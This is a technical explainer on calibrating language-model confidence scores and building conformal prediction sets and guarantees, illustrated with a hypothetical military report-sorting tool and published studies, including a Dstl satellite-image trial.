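When a tool returns only text, the confidence the model states may be the only practical score. The team can divide that percentage by 100 and apply any of the single-score methods. A stated 100% has an infinite logit, so the team needs to cap it, for instance at 99%, before using temperature or Platt scaling.

Temperature scaling cannot bring a score from above 50% to below it, because a score above 50% has a positive logit, and dividing a positive number by $T$ leaves it positive. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and its accuracy is 40%, no temperature can bring the confidence down to 40%. Platt scaling can, for example with a slope of 1 and a bias of −2.6.

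*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that the limit matters in practice. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and fitted each correction on 200 questions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the best temperature was at the top of the search range. The smallest Qwen model answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA correctly, so its calibration error after temperature scaling could not fall below 0.276. The measured error was 0.283, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

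Shen's results contain exceptions to his claim that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case and always beat temperature scaling. Platt scaling had a higher error than temperature scaling in six of the 22 combinations, and all three methods slightly increased an already small error for the largest Qwen model on science questions. A tool that is already close to calibrated may therefore be better left uncorrected.

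*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for stated confidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the raw calibration error ranged from 0.176 to 0.568. Platt scaling reduced it to between 0.008 and 0.036, and isotonic regression to between 0.054 and 0.078. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.021 on multiple-choice questions but left errors of 0.245 to 0.304 on the rest. Histogram binning was erratic and in one case raised the error from 0.176 to 0.232.

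The limit applies to a single score and matters less for the sorter. With six options, a high enough temperature can lower the top probability almost to one in six.

### How well the methods work

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, although Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a statistical test from 1958. Guo and colleagues compared six corrections on 19 combinations of dataset and neural network. For a large image classifier with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of categories, raised the error to 25.5% because it has far too many weights to fit on a small set.

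These results support temperature scaling less strongly for text than for images, though they are often cited as a reason to use it everywhere. Temperature scaling had the lowest error in 10 of the 15 image tests and in none of the four text tests. On one set of news articles it lowered the error from 8.0% to 4.1%, while histogram binning reached 3.6%. The networks were also tiny by current standards and chose from fixed categories.

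Ma and colleagues ran a more recent test on five open models, two of which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They used the average probability of the tokens in the final answer as the confidence score, and corrected this score on three sets of mathematics problems. The fitted temperatures were all above 1, ranging from 1.67 to 4.48, so every model was overconfident on every dataset. Isotonic regression had a lower error than temperature scaling in all 15 comparisons. On the hardest dataset, Qwen3-8B-Thinking answered 81% of the problems correctly, but its average confidence was nearly 100%. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.190 to 0.114, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.034.

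As few as 50 labeled examples were enough for a substantial improvement, and harder datasets needed fewer than easy ones. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a small random sample of easy problems contains few confident mistakes. The size of the calibration set and the number of errors in it therefore both matter. Fifty of the sorter's reports would include about ten errors, while fifty answers from a tool that is right 96% of the time would include about two.

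Other work gives less reason to prefer one flexible method over another. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective on proposed code changes, while Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression had calibration errors within 0.03 of each other. The paper sees little reason to use temperature scaling on a single score, since Platt scaling includes it as a special case. That seems right for tools that produce only one score, provided somebody checks the slope that Platt scaling fits.

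Shen's largest model has 14 billion parameters and Ma and colleagues' largest has 8 billion, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to the much bigger commercial models on GenAI.mil. The fitted values don't transfer from one task to another, since Shen's best temperature for the same 7-billion-parameter model was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

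If one temperature can't suit every task, the temperature can instead vary with the input. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small additional network to set a temperature for each token based on the model's internal state. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a calibration error of 0.298. A single temperature reduced it to 0.270 and the adaptive method to 0.125. *Thermometer* (2024) trains a network on many tasks so that it can predict a temperature for a new task from its unlabeled inputs.

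The large gain that Xie and colleagues report comes from both the training loss and the choice of fitting data. They fitted the single temperature with the usual loss, but trained the adaptive network with a special loss that pushes wrong predictions towards equal probabilities. With other losses, the same network reached only 0.149 and 0.226. They also fitted everything on general instructions unrelated to the test questions. This puts a single temperature at a disadvantage, because a team would normally fit it on its own task.

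Later results favor the simpler method. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring the calibration of agreement scores computed over several short answers to each question. One fitted temperature did better than adaptive temperatures, which they think overfit to filler words. It also did better than a form of Platt scaling that fits two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, where the version above fits only two in total.

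*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different problem, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one and the aim is to match the two models' probabilities. Using the ideal temperature for each token would have helped considerably, but networks trained to choose it did no better than one global temperature. An adaptive network is hard to justify for a tool like the sorter, which answers with a single letter.

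### What rescaling does to the ranking

If the team defers the 40% of reports with the lowest scores, first applying a strictly increasing map to a single score won't change which reports it defers. Shen proves more generally that every cutoff on the corrected score picks out the same cases as some cutoff on the raw score. Such a map therefore can't lower the selective risk at a given answer rate. It only lets the team read the cutoff as an expected accuracy.

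Temperature scaling of a single score always keeps different scores distinct and in the same order, and Platt scaling does too when its slope is positive. Isotonic regression creates ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, which leaves fewer places to put a cutoff. For the 500 sorted reports, it assigns the same confidence, 89%, to 200 of them. A team that wanted to defer 300 reports would have to split this group, and could use the raw scores to split it.

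With several options, the top probability after temperature scaling depends on all the logits. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) states that temperature and Platt scaling leave the confidence ranking of cases unchanged, and applies temperature scaling to image tasks with many categories. The claim does not always hold for such tasks, as two reports with six possible categories show. Report A has logits of 1 and 0 for two categories, and the other four are ruled out. Report B has a logit of 3 for one category and 0 for the other five.

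| Temperature | Report A, top probability | Report B, top probability | Deferred first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.47 | B |

Report B has five unlikely alternatives to its top category, and raising the temperature makes all of them more probable. Their combined probability grows from 20% at temperature 1 to 53% at temperature 2, while the probability of report A's only alternative grows from 27% to 38%. Above a temperature of about 1.24, B's top category is less probable than A's, so the sorter's fitted temperature of 1.5 would change which of these reports goes to an analyst first. The order of the categories within each report stays the same.

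The new order could be better or worse than the old one, because the temperature isn't fitted to improve ranking. The team should measure ranking ability before and after rescaling, and set its deferral cutoff only once the temperature is final. Lamb and colleagues found that their fitted temperature improved both ranking and calibration, but they applied it while the model was generating its answers. This changed which answers the model produced, which a correction applied afterwards can't do.

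### One temperature and a rare category

A temperature that fits the whole stream can be badly wrong for a small part of it. Suppose the sorter handles 2,000 reports a day and files 40 of them under cyber. After rescaling, its average confidence is 80% both overall and on the cyber reports, but only 20 of those 40 belong there. It gets 1,580 of the other 1,960 right, or 80.6%, so overall accuracy is 1,600 out of 2,000, which matches its average confidence. The 30-point gap on cyber reports adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the overall gap because they are only 2% of the total. An analyst on the cyber desk would still see an average confidence of 80% on reports when half of them are misfiled.

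Cruz and colleagues describe a stricter standard, in which scores must match frequencies within each subgroup as well as overall. One way to get closer to this standard is to fit a separate temperature for each category. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* cites a method of this kind, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also uses temperatures that differ by category. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) applies a related idea to data from several domains.

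The rescaling set contains only about ten reports filed under cyber, too few for a separate correction. If the true accuracy is 50%, anywhere from two to eight of them could easily be correct. With a sample of perhaps 100 or more, a separate correction could lower the displayed confidence on reports filed under cyber to about 50%. Unlike a single map for all reports, this would also change the ranking, probably for the better, since many reports misfiled under cyber would drop below the cutoff and go to an analyst.

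## Building conformal prediction sets for questions with listed answers

After rescaling, the sorter still misfiles 400 reports a day. Its team now uses conformal prediction to give analysts a list of categories for each report. The team set the error tolerance at 10%, so at least 90% of the lists should contain the correct category.

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022, *Conformal Risk Control*). The original version retrains the model for every new case, which is impractical for a large neural network. *Split* conformal prediction trains the model once and uses a separate calibration set. For the sorter, the calibration set is the threshold set of 500 labeled reports, with probabilities rescaled at a temperature of 1.5.

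### From 500 labeled reports to one list

1. **Score the labeled reports.** A *nonconformity score* measures how badly a category fits a report. The simplest is one minus the probability the tool gives that category, $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$. The team computes it for the correct category of each report, even if the tool chose another. A correct category with a probability of 75% scores 0.25, and one with 6% scores 0.94.
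2. **Rank the scores** from smallest to largest.
3. **Pick the threshold.** With $n$ cases and an error tolerance of $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score.
4. **Build the lists.** Nobody knows the correct category of a new report, so the tool scores all six and keeps those at or below the threshold: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\}$.

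Suppose the 451st smallest score is 0.86. The tool then lists every category with a probability of at least 14%. The supply report from the earlier examples gets 75% for supply, 10% for maintenance and at most 5% for each other category, so its list contains only supply. A report about a fuel truck with a broken axle might get 48% for supply and 37% for maintenance, so its list would contain both.

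The highest of six probabilities can't be below 16.7%, so at this threshold the tool's first choice is always on the list. In the threshold set, the lists therefore contain the correct category for all 400 correctly filed reports. They also contain it for 51 of the 100 misfiled ones. On a normal day, about 200 of the 2,000 lists would lack the correct category, compared with 400 wrong answers when the tool names only one category.

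A very accurate tool can produce empty lists. If its first choices are right more often than a 90% target requires, as GPT-5's would be on SALUTE's multiple-choice questions, the threshold excludes some of those choices and leaves their questions with no answer. Such a tool needs a stricter target, and a 98% target requires at least 49 labeled cases.

### Why the threshold works

To prove the coverage guarantee, we add the score of a new report's correct category to the 500 old scores. If the reports are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The correct category is on the list exactly when that rank is 451 or lower, so the probability that it is listed is 451/501, or 90.02%. Using the 450th score would give 89.8%, below the target. Ties can only raise the probability. Without them, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, average coverage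 exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, or 0.2 percentage points here.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. If the sorter assigned probabilities at random, the lists would still reach 90% coverage, but they would contain nearly every category. The guarantee does depend on the labels, because it covers the category that analysts would assign, even if they misread a category definition and that category is wrong.

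The 90.02% figure is also an average over all the threshold sets the team could have drawn. The team has only one, and its 451st score may be a little too high or too low. If the scores are continuous and the reports are independent draws from one source, the set coverage from a single threshold set follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.013. Most threshold sets would therefore give a long-run coverage between 87% and 93%, leaving about 150 to 250 lists incomplete each day.

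The standard deviation of coverage would be 0.041 with 50 labeled cases and 0.009 with 1,000. A team that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use a higher rank, which makes the lists somewhat longer. With 500 cases, it would use the 462nd smallest score.

### A simple score and an adaptive one

The simple score looks at one category at a time. An *adaptive* score adds up the probabilities of all the categories that are at least as likely as the one in question:

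$$s(x,y) = \sum_{c:\, p_c(x) \ge p_y(x)} p_c(x)$$

For the supply report, supply scores 0.75, maintenance 0.85, personnel 0.90 and cyber 0.94. The last two categories are tied and both score 1. The adaptive score needs its own threshold, which is again the 451st smallest of 500 scores. The table assumes a threshold of 0.97 for the adaptive score and 0.86 for the simple one.

| Report | Probabilities, highest first | Simple list | Adaptive list |
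| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply report | 75, 10, 5, 4, 3, 3% | 1 category | 4 categories |
| Fuel truck with broken axle | 48, 37, 6, 4, 3, 2% | 2 categories | 4 categories |
| Delayed crew change at a port | 30, 25, 20, 13, 7, 5% | 3 categories | 5 categories |

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which applied both scores to nine series of language models, cites a proof that the simple score can produce the smallest sets on average. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before answering, warns that the simple score's sets may include the correct answer too rarely in hard cases. For example, the simple list for the port report leaves out categories with a combined probability of 25%, so if the probabilities are accurate, one such list in four will lack the correct category. The adaptive list leaves out only 5%.

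In this form, the adaptive score produces empty lists for the clearest reports. If the tool gives one category a probability of 99%, that category scores 0.99, which is above the threshold, so it is left off the list. The team can fix this by always listing the most probable category, although coverage will then exceed 90%.

For the sorter, the simple score is the better starting point because short lists save analysts' time. The team should use the rescaling set to choose between the two scores, because the proof no longer applies if the team picks whichever looks better on the threshold set.

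Both scores need a probability for each option, which some closed models provide. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, computed these probabilities for GPT models from the log-probabilities that the supplier's interface returns. If a tool returns only text, the team can run it ten times on each report and use the share of runs that choose a category as that category's probability. But if the correct category never appears in the ten runs for 50 or more of the 500 reports, the 451st score is 1, and every list contains all six categories.

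### Tests on multiple-choice questions

The published tests of these methods on language models use school, professional and medical exam questions, and none of the tests described here uses defense material. The field is young; Ashby and colleagues found no relevant papers from before 2023, and the number published doubled between 2024 and 2025.

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-13B on four-option questions from 16 subjects in the MMLU exam collection. They averaged the model's probabilities over ten prompts. For each subject, they split the questions in half at random 100 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Average coverage was close to the 90% target in every subject. The sets were larger in subjects where the model did poorly, such as formal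 logic and college chemistry, and smaller in easy ones such as marketing. Listing just the model's top one or two options did not achieve the same coverage.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, which combined two models (Qwen and Jais), two languages, raw and rescaled probabilities, and three error levels. But many of the sets contained every option and so ruled out none. At a 90% target with rescaled probabilities, this was true of 25% of Qwen's sets in English and 40% in Arabic, and of 55% and 67% of Jais's. Rescaling hardly changed the average set size, though it reduced the number of sets with only one option.

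The near-perfect coverage in both tests is weak evidence that the method will work in operational use, because any correct program should reach the target coverage after a random split. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on high-school computer science and tested it on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%.

Set size is more informative than coverage because no theorem determines it in advance. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets. The models in these tests are weaker than the ones now on GenAI.mil, so the sorter's lists may well be shorter than the published ones. Measuring the difference would require testing the sorter on its own reports.

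Sets with similar average sizes can also differ in how useful they are. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared several methods for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, with 5,000 questions for calibration. Two methods reached 95% coverage with nearly the same average size, about 2.6 options out of four. Sets with more than one option made up 78% of the total for the first, a variant of the adaptive score, and 54% for the second, which is designed only to produce as many one-option sets as possible.

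The second method's sets averaged 2.6 options overall, so those with more than one option must have averaged four. The method therefore gave either a single answer or the complete list. This would suit a team that already plans to send every unclear report to an analyst. The first method, whose longer sets averaged about three options, would help an analyst more with the unclear reports.

### An average over all reports

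The 90% guarantee is an average over the whole stream of reports. Suppose 90% of the sorter's reports are routine and 10% are urgent, and set coverage is 94% on the routine reports and 54% on the urgent ones. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%. Of the day's 200 incomplete lists, 108 would be among the 1,800 routine reports and 92 among the 200 urgent ones. An officer who handles only urgent reports would find the correct category missing from almost half of the lists.

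The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each list length either. An analyst who sees a list with only "supply" may conclude that supply has a 90% chance of being correct, but the supply report had a rescaled probability of only 75%. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* reports that Qwen's one-option sets were correct 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic after rescaling, compared with 83.8% and 70.8% using raw probabilities.

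Some shortfall is unavoidable when many sets contain every option. Those sets are always correct, so if they make up 25% of the total and overall coverage is 90%, the other sets can average only about 87%. Kumar and colleagues had better results, with one-option sets close to 90% correct in most of their subjects. The two findings are a good reason to measure coverage separately for each set size before telling analysts how far to trust a set with a single category.

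No method can fully solve this by giving every report its own guarantee. In *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues point to several mathematical results that limit such guarantees for any method, not just conformal prediction. Guarantees for a few chosen groups are possible if each group has enough labeled cases.

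### Separate thresholds for groups and categories

The simplest remedy for the urgent reports is to give them their own threshold. The team calculates it by ranking the scores of the labeled urgent reports alone, then applies it only to new urgent reports. These reports will get longer lists, but 90% of the lists should contain the correct category. The same method works for any group the tool can identify when a report arrives, such as reports in one language or from one network.

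The threshold set has only about 50 urgent reports, so the threshold is the 46th smallest of 50 scores and the standard deviation of coverage is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the whole stream. To match the whole stream's precision, the team needs 500 urgent reports. It could get them by labeling 5,000 random reports, or by labeling 450 more drawn only from the urgent ones, which would take 15 hours at two minutes each.

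When each category has its own threshold, the tool tests a new report against all six, because nobody knows the report's category in advance. To decide whether to list cyber, for example, it compares the report's cyber score with those of labeled reports about cyber incidents. In the long run, the tool will then list cyber for at least 90% of reports about cyber incidents. It may also list cyber for many unrelated reports, so the cyber desk could get more irrelevant reports than before.

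About ten of the 500 reports concern cyber incidents, and the rule picks the largest of their ten scores. Coverage would average 91% across samples of ten reports, but one in 20 samples would give less than 74%. A 5% error tolerance requires at least 19 cases. With only ten, the team would have to include cyber in the answer set for every report to keep the guarantee.

The clearest published example of this problem is *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2025), which uses a model from VIEWS, an academic early-warning project, to predict monthly deaths from state-based conflict in each country. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and some of its inputs come from the topics of news articles. In the data, which cover 2000 to 2022, about 87% of country-months had no deaths, and the worst 1% accounted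 for nearly 75% of all deaths.

Because the answer is a number, the method gives an interval instead of a list. Over 1,000 random splits with a 90% target, the standard method's intervals contained the true number 92% of the time. They did so for 98% of the months without deaths but only 52% of the months with deaths, so a planner who relied on the overall figure would overestimate the intervals' reliability in the months that matter.

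Randahl and colleagues then set separate thresholds for ranges of fatalities, which they call bins. With one bin for zero deaths and another for everything else, coverage was 90% in both groups. It stayed at about 90% with four and with seven bins. Using bins made the intervals wider, and adding more bins widened them further. The intervals can also have gaps, so a forecast might be "no deaths, or between 20 and 60", which is harder to explain to a decision-maker.

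Coverage can still be uneven within a bin. In a simulation, two bins brought average coverage to 90% in the upper half of the outcomes, but coverage was 100% in the third quarter and 80% in the highest quarter. Four bins fixed this, but more bins leave fewer cases in each, so Randahl and colleagues advise users to choose bins for the ranges they care about rather than use as many as the data allow.

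This evidence comes from real conflicts, but it concerns numerical forecasts, not language models. The random splits also mix early and late months, and Randahl and colleagues admit that exchangeability is unlikely to hold fully for conflict data. They report similar results when they split the data by time, with slightly low coverage at the extremes, but do not give the figures.

### Bounding missed detections and other losses

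A list either contains the correct category or it doesn't, but many military tasks allow partial success. For example, a tool that marks vehicles in an image may find eight out of ten. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended conformal prediction to such cases with *conformal risk control*, which keeps the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of vehicles missed, below a limit.

The method needs a setting $\lambda$ that makes the output more inclusive as it rises, for example by lowering the score at which the tool displays a detection. It also needs a loss that never grows when $\lambda$ rises and never exceeds some maximum $B$. With $L_i(\lambda)$ as the loss on labeled case $i$, the team picks the smallest setting that satisfies

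$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ is the largest loss the new case could have, used because its actual loss is unknown. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so its expected loss can't exceed $\alpha$.

Suppose a new version of the sorter can file one report under several categories. If the broken fuel truck belongs under both supply and maintenance and the tool lists only supply, the loss is 0.5. With 500 labeled reports, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the losses can total at most 0.1 × 501 − 1 = 49.1. That allows 98 half-missed reports or 49 completely missed ones. If every loss is 0 or 1, at least 451 reports must be successes, the same threshold as before.

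Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images, setting a 10% limit on the average share missed. On medical images of polyps, with 1,000 calibration cases, the tool missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp area over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. On everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, with 4,000 calibration cases, it missed 9.96% of the kinds present, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

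The result is again an average over cases, and it weights each image equally. If a tool misses the only ship in one image and finds all nine in another, the average loss is 50%, although the tool missed only one of the ten ships. A commander who cares about the total number of missed ships would need a different loss.

The rule also fails for losses that can rise as the output becomes more inclusive. One example is the share of displayed detections that are false alarms, which may go up or down when the tool displays more detections. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the actual risk for such losses can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Nguyen and colleagues describe a newer article by Angelopoulos that extends the method to these losses.

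### The Dstl trial on satellite and drone images

The UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, has tested conformal risk control on surveillance images. Part of the motive was Tyche, a 150-kilogram satellite that UK Space Command launched in August 2024. Tyche takes pictures and videos of the Earth and can process them in orbit, but its link to the ground has limited capacity, so onboard software may have to select what to send.

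In *The Uncertain Object*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used program that draws boxes around objects in images. They chose a very small model that could run on a light satellite. They trained one version on 3.5-meter resolution images from the Vision-1 satellite and the other on drone images of floating objects.

YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image, then discards those with low scores. Operators normally leave the cutoff at its default value. The Dstl team chose it using conformal risk control, with two losses: whether the tool missed an object, and the share of objects missed. They also compared two scores, one for whether a box contains any object and another that also reflects the model's confidence in the object's type.

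The team tried error limits of 30%, 20% and 10% for the drone images, and 50%, 40% and 30% for the satellite images. Even the strictest satellite setting allowed the tool to miss up to 30% of the objects. Copley and colleagues write that missed objects are generally the most serious errors in intelligence work, but that too many false alarms frustrate analysts.

Both models gave some real objects scores close to zero, which probably explains the lenient limits. To catch those objects, the tool would have to display boxes scored as almost certainly empty, along with many false alarms. The distribution of scores also differed greatly between the two models, so a cutoff fitted for one can't be reused for the other.

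In another experiment, the team enlarged the boxes so that a chosen share would contain the whole object, which helps an analyst who must not overlook part of it. With a 20% error tolerance on the satellite images, many boxes hardly changed in size, but boxes could grow considerably where the model located objects poorly.

Copley and colleagues conclude that conformal methods are a simple and effective way to show an object detector's uncertainty, and suggest using them to help decide whether a model is ready for operational release. Their conclusion is reasonable for choosing a cutoff, but the guarantee assumes, as they openly state, that YOLO's initial boxes include every object of interest. If YOLO draws no box around a camouflaged vehicle, no cutoff can recover it. The guarantee also depends on future images resembling the calibration images, which is far from certain for a new satellite.

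The trial is the closest defense evidence for the methods described here, but it used images and no language model. Dstl's list of future work included conformal prediction for large language models, a test tool for assurance teams, and monitoring for changes in satellite data. The follow-up so far has also used images. Vicky Copley, the trial's lead author, helped edit a 2026 Royal Society theme issue on conformal prediction, introduced by Nguyen and colleagues. Her article in the issue, with Ben Hiett, uses conformal methods to judge the quality of artificial image data. The issue's only article on language models is a review by Ashby and colleagues, who work at universities. Dstl does not appear to have published a trial on language models.

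## Extending the guarantees to free-text answers

The report sorter has six possible answers, so it can check each one against a threshold. A summary of the day's reports could be worded in too many ways for any program to score them all. Researchers have tried giving the reader several sampled answers, cutting a text down to its safest claims, and making a statement vaguer until it is likely enough to be true. The tests described here used biographies, trivia, mathematics, news and medical questions, but no defense material.

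### A set of sampled answers

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, have the model write one answer at a time and add the acceptable ones to a set. Three settings control the process:

- **Quality.** The tool rejects an answer if the model gives its wording too low a probability.
- **Similarity.** It also rejects an answer that overlaps too much with one already in the set.
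- **Stopping.** Sampling ends when a score for the whole set, such as the highest probability of any answer in it, is high enough. In the tests it also ended after 20 samples.

The team tries many combinations of settings on labeled questions and counts the failures, meaning questions whose set has no acceptable answer. With $n$ questions, $k$ failures and an error limit of $\epsilon$, it computes

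$$p = P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n, \epsilon) \le k\bigr),$$

the chance of so few failures if the true rate were exactly $\epsilon$. A combination passes if $p$ is small. For a single combination tested on 500 questions with a 10% limit, 38 failures would pass at the 5% level and 39 would not. Testing many combinations gives more chances to pass by luck, so the procedure uses part of the labeled data to find promising ones and tests them in a fixed order on the rest.

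If a combination passes at the 5% level, the team can be 95% confident that at least 90% of new questions will get a set containing an acceptable answer. The guarantee doesn't identify that answer, so an analyst might receive five summaries and have to work out which one to believe. Quach and colleagues therefore also calibrate a rule that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct.

In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the method's average failure rate never exceeded the chosen limit and often matched it. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave answer sets less than half as large as those from taking a fixed number of samples.

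### When no sampled answer is correct

Suppose that for 30% of questions, none of the model's 20 sampled answers is correct. No combination of settings can then bring the failure rate below 30%. If the team sets a limit of 10%, the procedure reports that it found no valid setting, and the team must accept a higher limit or find a better model.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, criticize earlier sampling methods for assuming that a correct answer is always among the samples. Their method adds the known correct answer to the candidates if the model didn't produce it and, as they describe it, does this for test questions too. With a 75% target on trivia questions, its sets contained the correct answer 74.5% of the time. A fielded tool can't add the correct answer because nobody knows it yet, so the result is weak evidence of coverage in use.

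A more realistic treatment comes from Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. They let a prediction set include the label "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model hasn't given. To decide when the label is needed, they use the Good-Turing estimate, an old statistical method for judging how much remains unseen:

$$\text{unseen probability} \approx \frac{\text{answers seen exactly once}}{\text{samples taken}}$$

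In the earlier convoy example, seven of ten answers named depot A, two named depot B and one named depot C. Only depot C appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10. A similar formula, based on answers seen exactly twice, gives the expected reduction in this estimate from another sample, which is about two percentage points. The tool stops sampling when the expected reduction is too small to justify another sample.

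The estimated unseen probability measures how likely the model is to give a new answer, not whether any of its answers are correct. It is zero for a model that names the same wrong depot every time. The coverage guarantee still holds because the team fits the threshold on labeled questions, including those where the model never gave the correct answer.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with conformal language modeling and a variant called SCOPE-Gen, with each method using the same average number of samples. The table shows how often the sets included "everything else".

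| Questions | Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

A set with this label always counts as correct, so a low share of such sets matters as much as good coverage. The improvement is large, but the new method's inventors ran the comparison and had to modify both competing methods to include the label. Each dataset had only 250 to 300 questions, and the new method's 16% on mathematics had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random splits.

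### Removing doubtful claims

An analyst who asks for a summary usually wants a single text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes the least certain parts of a model's answer. A model splits the answer into claims, a scoring method rates how certain each one is, and the tool removes those that score below a fitted threshold. A model then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

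To fit the threshold, the team labels every claim in a set of $n$ past answers as correct or wrong. For each answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score of any wrong claim, or zero if there is none. Removing every claim that scores $r_i$ or less leaves only correct ones. The team ranks these values from lowest to highest and, as in split conformal prediction, takes the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as its threshold. If the new answer is exchangeable with the old ones, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ its own $r$ is at or below the threshold, so every claim the tool keeps is correct.

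Suppose the sorter's headquarters has a second tool that summarizes reports about a foreign airfield. Analysts have labeled 100 past summaries of eight claims each, which took about 27 hours at two minutes per claim. The tool writes ten more versions of each summary and scores a claim by how many of them support it. For an 80% target, the threshold is the 81st smallest of the 100 values. If that threshold is 7, the tool keeps only claims with a score of 8 or more.

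| Claim in the new summary | Score | Correct? | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three air-defense vehicles left the airfield on May 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The vehicles returned on May 4 | 6 | Yes | No |
| A fuel convoy arrived on May 4 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| The convoy had 14 trucks | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| The convoy came from depot A | 7 | No, depot B | No |
| Two transport aircraft landed on May 5 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
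| The aircraft carried spare parts | 4 | Yes | No |
| One runway is closed for repairs | 5 | Yes | No |

The tool removes the wrong claim about the depot, but it also removes three correct claims, including the one about the closed runway. A 90% target uses the 91st smallest value. If that value is 9, only the first claim remains. If it is 10, the summary is empty, which counts as a success because an empty summary contains no wrong claims. A supplier who reports the share of fully correct summaries should therefore also report how much text is left and how many summaries are empty.

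Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies. On short biographies, the share of answers without a wrong claim rose from 25–30% to about 80%, and the method kept roughly half of the claims. Most of these biographies lost about half their claims, so the method was not just deleting every claim from the hardest ones. On questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics solutions, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method removed only a tenth of the claims.

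These are good results, but each random split used only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, and the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### True claims that mislead on their own

The shortened airfield summary contains no false statement, but it is misleading because it includes the departure of three air-defense vehicles and omits their return a day later. A planner could conclude that the airfield has lost part of its protection.

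Mohri and Hashimoto assume that a merged text is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct. The airfield summary satisfies this assumption because its labels record only whether each claim is true, not whether it needs another claim beside it. In one of their mathematics examples, the tool removed a wrong step and left an equation with one term still to be worked out. A reader can see that gap, but can't see that a sentence is missing from a smoothly rewritten summary.

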